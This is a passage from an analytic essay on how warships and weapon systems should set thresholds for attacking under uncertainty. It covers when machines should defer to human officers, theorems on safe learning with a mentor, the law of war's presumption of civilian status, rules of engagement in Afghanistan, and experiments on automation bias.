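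Wald's test assumes that the readings are independent and that there is no deadline. As a deadline approaches, the two limits should move closer together, and at the last moment they meet at the ordinary attack threshold of 0.75. A crew might then attack on evidence that would have been too weak a minute earlier, which is reasonable only if the deadline is real.

Planning further observations is much harder when an opponent is acting at the same time. Booker and Musman's demonstration uses a network of only four computers, with sensors that sometimes show a healthy machine as compromised or a compromised one as healthy. In one version, the attacker does nothing in nine rounds out of ten, so the defender often has time to wait, but the best policy still includes a long chain of steps to deal with repeated sensor errors. In other versions, the best policy has more than 100,000 decision points.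 Booker and Musman doubt that a person in a hurry could make such decisions well, and they expect many cyber attacks to move too fast for a human to approve the response.

### When the machine should ask

Asking a human is another way of looking again. In 1957, C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, showed how to let a classifier reject a case and leave it to someone else. The machine should decide by itself only if its best guess has a lower expected loss than rejecting the case.

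Suppose that asking an officer carries a regret of 15, for the delay and the officer's attention, and that the officer is always right. Asking is then better than both attacking and holding fire when p, the probability that the aircraft is hostile, is between 0.15 and 0.95. The machine would ask after one or two flags, and attack without asking after three. In general, if asking carries a regret of c, the range is c/M to 1 − c/A, where M is the regret of a missed threat and A is the regret of a mistaken attack.

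An officer who makes mistakes is worth asking less often. If the officer misjudges hostile and harmless aircraft equally often, at a rate e, asking has an expected regret of

c + e(100p + 300(1 − p)).

| | Officer always right | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking costs 15 | 0.15 to 0.95 | 0.38 to 0.91 | 0.54 to 0.87 |
| Asking costs 40 | 0.40 to 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.77 |

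When asking carries a penalty of 15, an officer who is wrong 10 per cent of the time is worth asking after two flags but not after one. If the officer is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the machine should decide for itself in both cases, and after two flags it would attack. Overload makes officers slower and less accurate, which narrows the band where asking is worthwhile from both ends. By this arithmetic, the machine would ask least when its officers are busiest, which is also when a navy might most want a person involved. A navy that finds this unacceptable needs more officers or fewer doubtful cases, or it can forbid the machine to attack alone and accept more missed threats.

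Better sensors can reduce losses more than a perfect human adviser. At its original setting, the first sensor flags about 680 of the 10,000 tracks in the earlier example. Referring them all to an infallible officer would add 10,200 to the total loss, and the ten hostile aircraft the sensor missed would add 1,000. The total of 11,200 is worse than the 9,300 for two independent sensors with no officer. Referring only the tracks that both sensors flag sends the officer 205 cases and reduces the total loss to about 5,000.

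Chow's rule uses only the machine's uncertainty. But an officer may be much more likely to judge one aircraft correctly than another with the same probability of being hostile, for example if the first is within sight of a lookout and the second is hidden in cloud. In a method called "learning to defer", engineers also train the software to predict how well a human would do on each case, so that it refers the cases where the human is likely to do better. It may keep a doubtful case if it predicts that the human would do even worse. The method needs records of human decisions on similar cases, with the right answers, and a navy has few of these for real attacks. The records are also a poorer guide to the officer's judgement if the officer is tired or the crew has changed.

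Engineers can also set fixed points at which a machine must stop and ask. In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) propose two thresholds for a software agent. Below the first, the agent carries on; between the two, it has to consider safer alternatives; and above the second, a human takes over. The agent is meant to stop only when carrying on could have bad consequences, not every time it meets something new.

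In their simulations, the rate of undetected failures was 96 per cent with sensor monitoring alone and nearly zero with the gate. When they applied the gate to recordings of seven language models given 208 harmful tasks, it improved refusals for only the two models that already refused more than 80 per cent of the tasks. In one case refusals rose from 84.1 to 90.9 per cent. Their measure of regret, unlike the one used here, rises when users answer slowly, refuse prompts or abandon tasks. That makes some sense for a device that looks after an elderly patient, one of their examples, but there is no such record for an approaching aircraft.

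### Why one fatal error breaks the usual guarantees

So far, someone has had to supply the probabilities and judge how bad each outcome would be. A machine might instead learn from experience when to act and when to ask, but the standard guarantees about a learner's average regret assume that it can recover from its mistakes.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of how learning by trial and error can fail. A learner has two actions. In one world, the first earns 1 point each round the learner chooses it, and the second leads permanently to a state that earns nothing, which Kosoy calls a trap. In another world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out safely, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them. Algorithms that explore at random do worse still, since they eventually enter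 every trap they encounter.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, meaning situations the learner can't recover from, or that someone regularly resets the learner to its starting point. Less obviously, they can avoid it by comparing the learner with the best it could do from its current position. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that this measure counts a learner as successful after a catastrophic mistake if no action could improve its position. For example, a ship that had destroyed an airliner could still get a perfect score for its decisions afterwards.

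Robotics researchers often use "irreversible" in a milder sense. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to recognise and avoid states they couldn't escape alone, and to call for help if they entered one. Their method needed less training and fewer interventions than earlier ones. In their example, a robot arm pushes an object off a table, and a person can put it back. A person can't undo a mistaken lethal strike, so a weapon needs help before it makes the error.

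### Learning safely with a mentor

Kosoy's solution lets the learner hand any decision to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It picks one according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. It updates its beliefs from everything it sees and drops hypotheses that become very improbable. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take that action, and if so, it delegates the decision.

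The proof requires an adviser who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The adviser can otherwise be mediocre, and the learner can eventually outperform it. If the learner plans about 10,000 rounds ahead, the bound on total regret is on the order of 1,000 and the number of delegations is on the order of ten. These figures leave out constants that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. The guarantee covers only worlds with a finite number of states and actions.

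*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers a learner whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. The number of possible situations can be infinite. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Its score for the round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall score is the product of the scores for all rounds, so small risks add up. A learner that is 99.9 per cent safe in each round has only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds.

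Their first theorem concerns a learner that asks its mentor for help less and less often as the number of rounds grows. In the worst case, the learner's chance of causing a catastrophe approaches certainty, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where the right action in one region gives no information about the right action in the next. The learner can ask about only a few regions and has to guess in the others. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but there are enough of them to make a catastrophe almost inevitable.

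The second theorem shows that the learner can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The theorem also assumes that similar situations call for similar actions, so that advice about one is nearly as safe in another close to it. The algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to propose an action. If the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended that action, the algorithm asks the mentor. As the number of rounds grows, the learner's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks.

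The 2025 paper extends this to a learner whose actions determine which situations it meets later, with no resets, and which must do useful work as well as stay safe. It measures regret against a mentor run separately from the same starting point, so a learner that falls into a trap accumulates regret for every round it spends there. The proof splits that regret into the harm from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have, and the harm from acting worse than the mentor in the situations the learner reaches. An algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe keeps both small. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that a learner can do well in an unknown, high-stakes world of unlimited size while gradually ceasing to need help.

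The learner's requests for help can decline extremely slowly. If each situation takes n numbers to describe, the bound on the share of rounds in which the learner asks is proportional to T to the power −1/(2n + 2), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, with ten numbers the bound is still about 53 per cent after a million rounds, and it would take 10²² rounds to reach 10 per cent. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting from existing data could improve the rates considerably.

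### What the theorems leave out in war

In these models the mentor always answers, and nothing happens while the learner waits. A jammed drone has no mentor, and a warship's crew may get an answer only after the missile has arrived. Plaut and colleagues leave learning without a mentor to future work. One idea is to learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. However, close calls in air defence are rare, and a learner can draw the wrong lesson from them, as the captains in the Gulf did after Stark.

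For sufficiently simple classes of policy, the 2024 guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses every situation. But the adversary can't change which situations resemble each other, and the learner has to measure that resemblance perfectly. The 2025 paper compares this to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar cases, which nobody knows how to build. The paper also assumes that the learner can see the whole state of the world. A bomber that flies exactly like an airliner violates that assumption, because the learner sees a familiar situation and has no reason to ask for help. An enemy could also send many strange but harmless objects, so that the learner floods its mentor with questions. The theorems count those questions but don't account for the mentor getting tired.

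The most serious omission is the mentor's errors. Kosoy requires an adviser who never makes a fatal mistake. Plaut and colleagues allow a worse mentor, but promise only that the learner will do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor is a captain who would have fired on Flight 655, a learner that also fires has no regret by their measure. For any high-stakes use, the 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that if there is none, it may be better not to build the application.

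## How do the law of war and rules of engagement handle doubt?

The law of war limits what a navy may attack and requires it to check targets first, so a navy cannot set its attack threshold by weighing regrets alone. The main written rules on doubt are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It does accept some of the rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Rules of engagement turn these general duties into orders that a crew can follow.

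### What the treaty requires

Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 similarly requires an attacker in doubt to presume that the enemy is not using houses, schools, places of worship or other objects that normally serve civilian purposes for military action.

Neither article defines doubt. If the slightest doubt counted, an attack would require a probability of 1 that the target was lawful, and hardly any attack would be allowed. States have resisted that reading. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops.

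Proportionality deals with harm to civilians near a lawful target. Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose a missile launcher stands beside a house that is equally likely to be empty or to hold four civilians, and a strike would kill anyone inside. The attacker should count two expected deaths and judge whether that is excessive compared with the advantage of destroying the launcher. The treaty doesn't set a number of deaths that counts as excessive, and the comparison doesn't help the attacker decide whether the target is a launcher or a water tanker.

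Article 57 also obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the Minab strike violated these duties even if nobody meant to hit a school. On the warship, a captain who had two flags and could safely have taken a third reading, but fired without it, would have failed to do everything feasible.

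Most of these rules are meant to protect civilians on land. For combat at sea or in the air, Article 57 of the protocol requires "all reasonable precautions", a slightly weaker phrase, but the captain must still try to identify the aircraft.

### The reasonable commander

A commander who meets these duties can attack the wrong target without breaking the law. The usual test is what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. In 1948, an American tribunal applied a version of this test to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had ordered the destruction of towns in northern Norway because he thought Soviet troops were close behind his retreating army. They weren't, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly believed the danger was urgent, based on the facts as they appeared to him.

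In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. This test fits the case for judging decisions by expected regret rather than by outcome. A commander can't excuse himself by saying he never read a report that was available to him. But reasonable officers often disagree, and a commander breaks the law only if his judgement falls outside the range of reasonable ones, which means that many terrible errors are not violations.

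### What the United States changed in 2023

When the Department of Defense first published its Law of War Manual in 2015, it denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix military targets with civilians. Critics answered that the presumption is widely recognised as customary law. The Department changed its position in a July 2023 revision, which *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) describes in detail.

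Commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. They may still attack "even if they have some doubt", provided they decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce the risk to civilians. Good faith means honestly believing that the target is military. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

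These are nearly the same quantities as in the threshold calculation. The risk to civilians corresponds to A, the regret of a mistaken attack. The risk to friendly forces and the lost advantage correspond to M, the regret of a missed threat. The time available determines whether the crew can look again. A commander following the manual can therefore accept more doubt when waiting is more dangerous.

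The presumption and the calculation lead to different decisions when the only evidence is a base rate. Suppose intelligence suggests that four in five men of military age in a valley are fighters. With a threshold of 0.75, a purely statistical rule would let soldiers shoot any of them on sight. Under the manual, soldiers may not shoot someone merely because he is a man of military age, since that evidence is speculative. The presumption would have little force if a commander could count the intelligence about the valley as additional information. Under the same presumption, a high base rate during a raid cannot by itself justify the warship firing at an aircraft about which the crew knows nothing else.

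Some lawyers doubt that the revision changed much. *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a post from West Point's Lieber Institute, suggests that the presumption may merely repeat the older guidance about good faith and available information. In another Lieber Institute post, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts call "presumption" a misnomer. The change is clearer for buildings. According to the legal site Lawfare, an Army law handbook had taught that the United States did not apply the presumption to objects as a matter of law, whereas the revised manual gives a civilian school as an example of an object that commanders must presume is protected.

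The revision also lists ways to verify a target, including checking it against no-strike lists, reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals, and sending warnings that may draw a revealing response. Congressional critics had wanted the manual to require "all feasible precautions", as the protocol does, but the Department kept "feasible precautions".

### How rules of engagement apply the law

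Rules of engagement are stricter than the law because they also reflect policy, as Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* explains. A government may forbid a lawful attack because it would anger an ally or turn local people against its troops.

Most American rules require positive identification before an attack. Orders for the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined it as "reasonable certainty" that the proposed target was a legitimate military target, and told soldiers who lacked it to ask their next higher commander. Troops fighting a regular army can usually establish this from what the target is, such as a tank or a soldier in uniform, but they often have to judge fighters in ordinary clothes by their behaviour. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and under the standing American rules "imminent" need not mean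 immediate.

Hostile intent is easy to misread. CNA (2018), a US defence research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), from JCOA, the Joint Staff's lessons-learned division, adds that troops often made this mistake when they fired in self-defence at people whose behaviour looked threatening.

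In May 2011, American soldiers in Kunar province, who had been attacked every day for a week, saw four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. One seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and their commander approved an attack. The four were girls cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The attack killed one of them and wounded others. Each clue made some sense given what the soldiers expected, but nobody had enough evidence that these people were about to attack.

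Planners assess the risk to bystanders with a collateral damage estimate, which combines the weapon's blast and accuracy with the surrounding buildings and the number of people likely to be there at that hour. If the estimate is too high, they can choose a smaller weapon, a different angle or a time when the street is empty. A more senior person has to approve the strike if the expected deaths exceed a set number. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US defense secretary had to approve air strikes that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Commanders reportedly proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them. Such a limit determines who takes responsibility for the deaths but doesn't necessarily prevent them.

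Planners who estimate collateral damage also assume that they have identified the target correctly. If they have listed a school as a barracks, the strike could kill everyone inside even if their estimate of the harm to the neighbours is accurate.

In 2013, the Obama administration set a stricter standard for strikes on terrorism suspects outside active war zones. It required near certainty both that the suspect was present and that the strike would not kill or injure civilians. Even if each condition were 95 per cent likely to hold, and the two were independent, about one strike in ten would fail at least one.

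The results were mixed. In Yemen, CNA found that the rate of civilian casualties rose in 2013 and 2014 while success against senior terrorist leaders declined. In Pakistan, the rate fell in both years, though success against leaders also declined in 2014. Officials can adopt a strict standard without getting the intelligence they need to meet it.

### What ratio does a standard imply?

The law of war sets no probability that a commander must reach before attacking, and "reasonable certainty" and "near certainty" have no agreed numerical values. Under the threshold formula, an officer who attacks only above some probability t acts as if a mistaken attack were t/(1 − t) times as bad as a missed threat.

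The table applies this to the warship. The third column shows what the regret of a missed threat would have to be to justify each threshold, with the regret of a mistaken attack kept at 300. The last two columns show how many independent flags the crew would need.

| Probability required | Mistaken attack to missed threat | Implied regret of a missed threat | Flags needed if one track in 50 is hostile | Flags needed if one in five is hostile |
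|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 100 | Two | One |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 16 | Three | Two |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 3 | Three | Three |

If every death counts equally and hundreds of passengers could die, a threshold of 0.99 makes sense only if a missed threat would kill about three sailors, even though the threshold may sound like ordinary prudence. Two officers who take "reasonable certainty" to mean 0.75 and 0.95 disagree by a factor of six about how much worse a mistaken attack is than a missed threat. They may never discover this disagreement, because both would say they were reasonably certain.

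Hidden disagreement of this kind is a good reason to set numerical standards. Engineers can also test a system against a number, but not against a phrase. In a hypothetical scenario on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, a commander has 90 seconds to act on a target recommendation with a confidence score of 0.94. Published Australian doctrine doesn't settle what standard applies to that decision. One of the proposals on the site is to require a second approver when an AI-recommended strike exceeds a set level of risk.

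In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) maintains that technical indicators can never replace the human judgement the law requires, such as whether someone is a lawful target. It accepts that software can inform the decision. But attackers have to assess information from all available sources, so a commander who relies on one system's output is unlikely to have met that obligation.

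A fixed confidence threshold also has practical problems. A raw confidence score of 0.99 may correspond to a much lower probability that the identification is correct, and the threshold can't reflect how much time the crew has or how many lives are at stake. Officers may also come to treat the number as permission and stop checking once a target reaches 0.95. The threshold would be safer as a minimum. Nobody could attack a target that scored below it, and the commander would still have to verify any target that scored above it and decide whether attacking was justified.

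### Why self-defence is different

Even a minimum level of certainty would have to vary with the situation. Suppose planners want to bomb a building that threatens nobody. A mistaken attack would carry a regret of 300, and delaying the strike by a day to check would carry a regret of 3 if the building is military. They should attack today only if they are more than 99 per cent sure that it is military. On the warship, where missing a threat carries a regret of 100, the threshold is 75 per cent.

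If the object is certainly unmanned and is either a missile or a harmless decoy, a mistaken shot wastes an interceptor. If that waste is given a regret of 1, the ship should fire at anything more than about 1 per cent likely to be a missile. This low threshold is dangerous if the crew wrongly believes the object is unmanned, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

Self-defence justifies acting on weaker evidence because waiting may be fatal and the chance to respond may disappear. That reasoning depends on how much time is left, and troops sometimes invoke self-defence when they have plenty. In February 2010, a Predator drone crew watched a group of vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, for about three and a half hours. American special forces were expecting an attack, but the vehicles changed direction several times and ended up about 12 kilometres away. Analysts studying the video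 reported children, but the drone crew did not pass this on to the ground force. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, treating them as an immediate threat and causing 23 civilian casualties, according to CNA.

The soldiers on the ground may have honestly believed they were in danger. But there were hours of video and no attack was under way, so their situation was closer to a planned strike than to the warship's last three minutes, and it called for nearly as much certainty as a planned strike.

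### Did stricter rules cost anything in Afghanistan?

The best-known attempt to tighten such rules during a war began in mid-2009, after an American air strike at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by US estimates. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of the NATO-led force, ISAF, that June, ordered troops to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to die. Planners began placing snipers in advance so that troops would need fewer bombs, and using surveillance before an operation to learn the normal pattern of local activity.

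Felter and Shapiro (2017) report in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* that civilian casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan forces fell by 28 per cent in the following year. The number of civilians ISAF killed or wounded per combat incident also halved, from about 0.04 to 0.02. CNA describes the changes as a "win-win", with no apparent harm to missions or increase in friendly casualties.

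The evidence that civilian harm fell is much better than the evidence that the reduction didn't hurt mission success or increase friendly casualties. CNA's claim that it did neither comes from the JCOA paper, which summarises earlier studies and gives no figures for either outcome. Coalition deaths rose in 2010, but so did the number of troops and the amount of fighting, so any claim that the rules didn't contribute depends on how analysts adjusted for those changes. JCOA also acknowledges that reliable counts of civilian casualties began only in 2009, the year the policy changed, which leaves only a few months for comparison. In Felter and Shapiro's data, the decline in civilian harm started in late May, before McChrystal issued his written directive in July, which suggests that commanders' attention mattered as well as the rules.

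Rachel Reid and her co-authors report a widely cited fall in ISAF's share of civilian deaths, from 39 per cent in 2008 to 9 per cent in 2012. Part of that fall could have come from the Taliban killing more people. Total civilian deaths rose sharply in the first year of the new policy, mostly because of the Taliban.

Restraint might plausibly protect troops, because killing civilians can provoke attacks and discourage people from giving information. A 2010 study by ISAF's advisers found that attacks on coalition forces increased for 14 weeks after ISAF killed civilians. In Iraq, the median incident in which coalition forces harmed civilians led to about two more insurgent attacks in a district over the next two weeks, and about 1.6 fewer tips from the public across the province in the next week. The regret of a mistaken attack should include these later losses. Felter and Shapiro are careful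 about where this applies, but Felter had led the advisory team that promoted the policy, so he was not a neutral observer.

### Do tight rules endanger troops?

Many soldiers objected to the restrictions on firepower. An Army Ranger company commander told Felter and Shapiro about a unit that came under fire from a thick-walled compound, with one Ranger seriously wounded. The unit couldn't stop the shooting with its own weapons, so it asked for a Hellfire missile from a helicopter. Its superiors refused and ordered it to withdraw. A British sergeant in Helmand complained that the enemy was shooting at his men and they couldn't shoot back. The restrictions protected Taliban fighters as well as civilians, and they disappointed Afghan soldiers who relied on American firepower.

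McChrystal's directive acknowledged that restraint put troops at risk, and it did not remove their right to defend themselves. When General David Petraeus replaced him in July 2010, he gave protecting troops and protecting civilians equal moral weight and forbade subordinate commanders to add restrictions of their own. The ban was sensible because caution can accumulate down a chain of command. Suppose a general considers a mistaken attack nine times as bad as a missed threat, which implies a probability threshold of 0.9 for attacking. If three levels below him each double the ratio to be safe, the ratio becomes 72 to 1, and the soldiers apply a threshold of about 0.986 instead of the 0.9 the general intended.

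The two sides are partly arguing about different measures. Better surveillance and well-placed snipers give soldiers more evidence or more options, so they can reduce both kinds of error. Refusing an air strike to a unit under fire accepts more danger to soldiers to reduce the danger to civilians. The claim of "no apparent cost" is easy to believe for the first kind of measure. For the second, accounts like the Ranger commander's show that some soldiers suffered for it, though nobody has published a count of such cases.

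Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, sides with the critics. He promised "no stupid rules of engagement" early in the 2026 war with Iran, according to RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*, and by then the Pentagon had cut the staff who worked to prevent and investigate civilian casualties by about 90 per cent. Senior officers had advised him to keep the civilian-protection programme, Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. By August the Pentagon was considering restoring up to half of the posts.

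Afghanistan is an imperfect guide to a war between states. Felter and Shapiro argue that civilian casualties matter much less militarily in such a war, where armies don't depend on local people for information. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024) still recommends that commanders in a major war track where civilians are, as they do with their own forces and the enemy. Better identification also helps troops in such a war. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties, by CNA's count.

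## Does human approval reduce costly errors?

Requiring a human to approve every attack gives that person a veto over the machine. The veto reduces costly errors only if the person decides in time and stops enough mistaken attacks to outweigh the justified ones they also stop. Experiments show how people can misjudge which attacks to stop, and research on soldiers and emergency services describes how they can decide too late.

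### When a veto helps

Let q be the share of the machine's proposed attacks that are mistaken, c the share of those mistaken attacks that the officer stops, and v the share of the correct attacks that the officer also stops. With A and M as before (the regret of a mistaken attack and of a missed threat), approval lowers total regret when

qcA > (1 − q)vM.

Any harm from the delay is added to the right-hand side.

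Suppose the warship's software proposes an attack whenever both sensors flag an aircraft. Over the 10,000 tracks in the earlier example, it proposes 205 attacks, about 24.5 of them against harmless aircraft, so q is about 0.12. For approval to reduce regret, the officer must be about 2.5 times as likely to stop a mistaken attack as a correct one. Without an officer, total regret is 9,300.

| Mistaken attacks the officer stops | Correct attacks the officer stops | Change in total regret |
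|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | −6,080 |
| 60% | 10% | −2,605 |
| 30% | 15% | +503 |
| 20% | 20% | +2,140 |

The officer who stops 60 per cent of mistaken attacks and 10 per cent of correct ones prevents about 15 errors but causes about 18. He still reduces the total harm, because a mistaken attack is three times as bad as a missed threat. An officer who vetoes one attack in five regardless of the target does more harm than good.

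More accurate software is harder to improve with a human veto. If the software required three flags before proposing an attack, only about 1.2 of its 173 proposals would be mistaken, and for the veto to help, the officer would have to be 47 times as likely to stop a mistaken attack as a correct one. Even an officer who caught every mistake would do more harm than good by rejecting more than about 2 per cent of the correct proposals. A veto also can't help with threats the software fails to report, which under the two-flag rule include 20 of the hostile aircraft.

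### Following bad advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) looked for automation bias, or undue trust in a machine, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Each participant quickly saw eight pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but nobody told participants that its opinions were random.

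When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Accuracy in those cases was 54 per cent in the laboratory, down from 72 per cent for first answers, and 41 per cent online, down from 65 per cent. Participants reversed their decisions about whether to kill about as often. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants deferred to a talking humanoid 68 per cent of the time and to a plain machine with a text box 65 per cent.

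These numbers are alarming, but the participants had little chance to discover that the robot's answers were random, because they got no feedback and completed only 12 rounds. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would have disagreed with a typical laboratory participant in about four rounds, and this one disagreed in six. A navy, by contrast, can test its software and tell officers how often it errs. Holbrook and colleagues also acknowledge that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures and wasn't particularly stressful.

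In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task closer to the warship's. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

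Participants switched their answers 23 per cent of the time. The probability of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the scale, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. Few people were at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching is also not necessarily an error, since someone who is nearly guessing may be sensible to take advice. The average participant got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5.

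*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer after wrong advice from the AI about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, but the public did not.

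The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that military training made the difference. The cadets also scored higher during practice, at 77 per cent to the public's 52, and three years of public exposure to AI separated the two surveys. The cadets took a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, so this too was very unlike combat.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 per cent figure looks doubtful because the 516 cadet trials they analyse roughly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or 524). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change. So the experiment measures how often cadets gave up a right answer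 after AI advice, but gives no usable estimate of v.

Research on real weapon controls is consistent with the surveys. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, helped plan the interface for supervising the Navy's Tactical Tomahawk missiles, including which steps to leave to people. Her test of a simple decision aid revealed a potential for automation bias. The bias seems to get worse when tasks are harder. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft, people switched about three percentage points more often.

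Reliability can have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If so, the officer would be least watchful with the three-flag software, whose rare mistakes are the hardest to veto without doing more harm than good.

Advice can change people's values as well as their estimates. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended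 the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

No group reconsidered its decisions without advice, so some cadets may have changed theirs simply because someone asked them twice. Still, the result complicates the proposal that machines should estimate probabilities while commanders decide what lives and targets are worth, because software that also recommends an action may influence the commander's values too.

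### Deciding too late

A person can also fail by not answering. Alison, Power and colleagues (2015), in *Decision inertia*, studied 194 people from 14 agencies, including the police, fire and ambulance services and the military, during a two-day simulated disaster. They use "decision inertia" to mean failing to act while struggling to choose between options that seem equally bad. The person knows a decision is necessary but keeps deliberating, sometimes until it is too late to choose.

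Shortland and Alison (2019), in *Colliding sacred values*, developed a theory of such "least-worst" decisions from the accounts of soldiers who had fought in places such as Iraq and Afghanistan. As the title suggests, some of the hardest choices are between two values that a soldier is unwilling to trade against each other, such as protecting comrades and sparing civilians. A commander who accepts a ratio between A and M has made that trade in advance, but one who regards the trade as forbidden cannot settle the matter by thinking longer.

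Anticipated regret helps to explain the delay. *The psychology of doing nothing*, a review of research on why people avoid decisions, lists it among the main causes, along with the difficulty of choosing. After two flags, the warship's officer can imagine regretting either the killing of 300 passengers or the loss of 100 sailors. Another minute of thought postpones both regrets. Unless a new reading arrives, the probability that the aircraft is hostile is still 0.88, and the aircraft is closer. When time runs out, the ship has in effect held fire, which has an expected regret of 88, compared with 36 for attacking.

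People may also feel safer doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. The officer on the Stark did not show inertia, because he saw no threat and so no painful choice.

Unanswered requests therefore count as vetoes. The officer who stops 60 per cent of mistaken attacks and 10 per cent of correct ones no longer provides a net benefit if he fails to answer about one request in five.

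The evidence on inertia comes from exercises and soldiers' recollections. It describes a recognisable failure but does not show how often officers freeze, so nobody can yet put a realistic number into that calculation. An uncertain officer might also adopt the machine's answer to avoid the struggle of deciding. In Holbrook's laboratory experiment, the people who gave way to the robot followed its advice without becoming more confident that it was right. Their average confidence was 49 per cent at the start and 48 per cent at the end.

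### Compared with which human?

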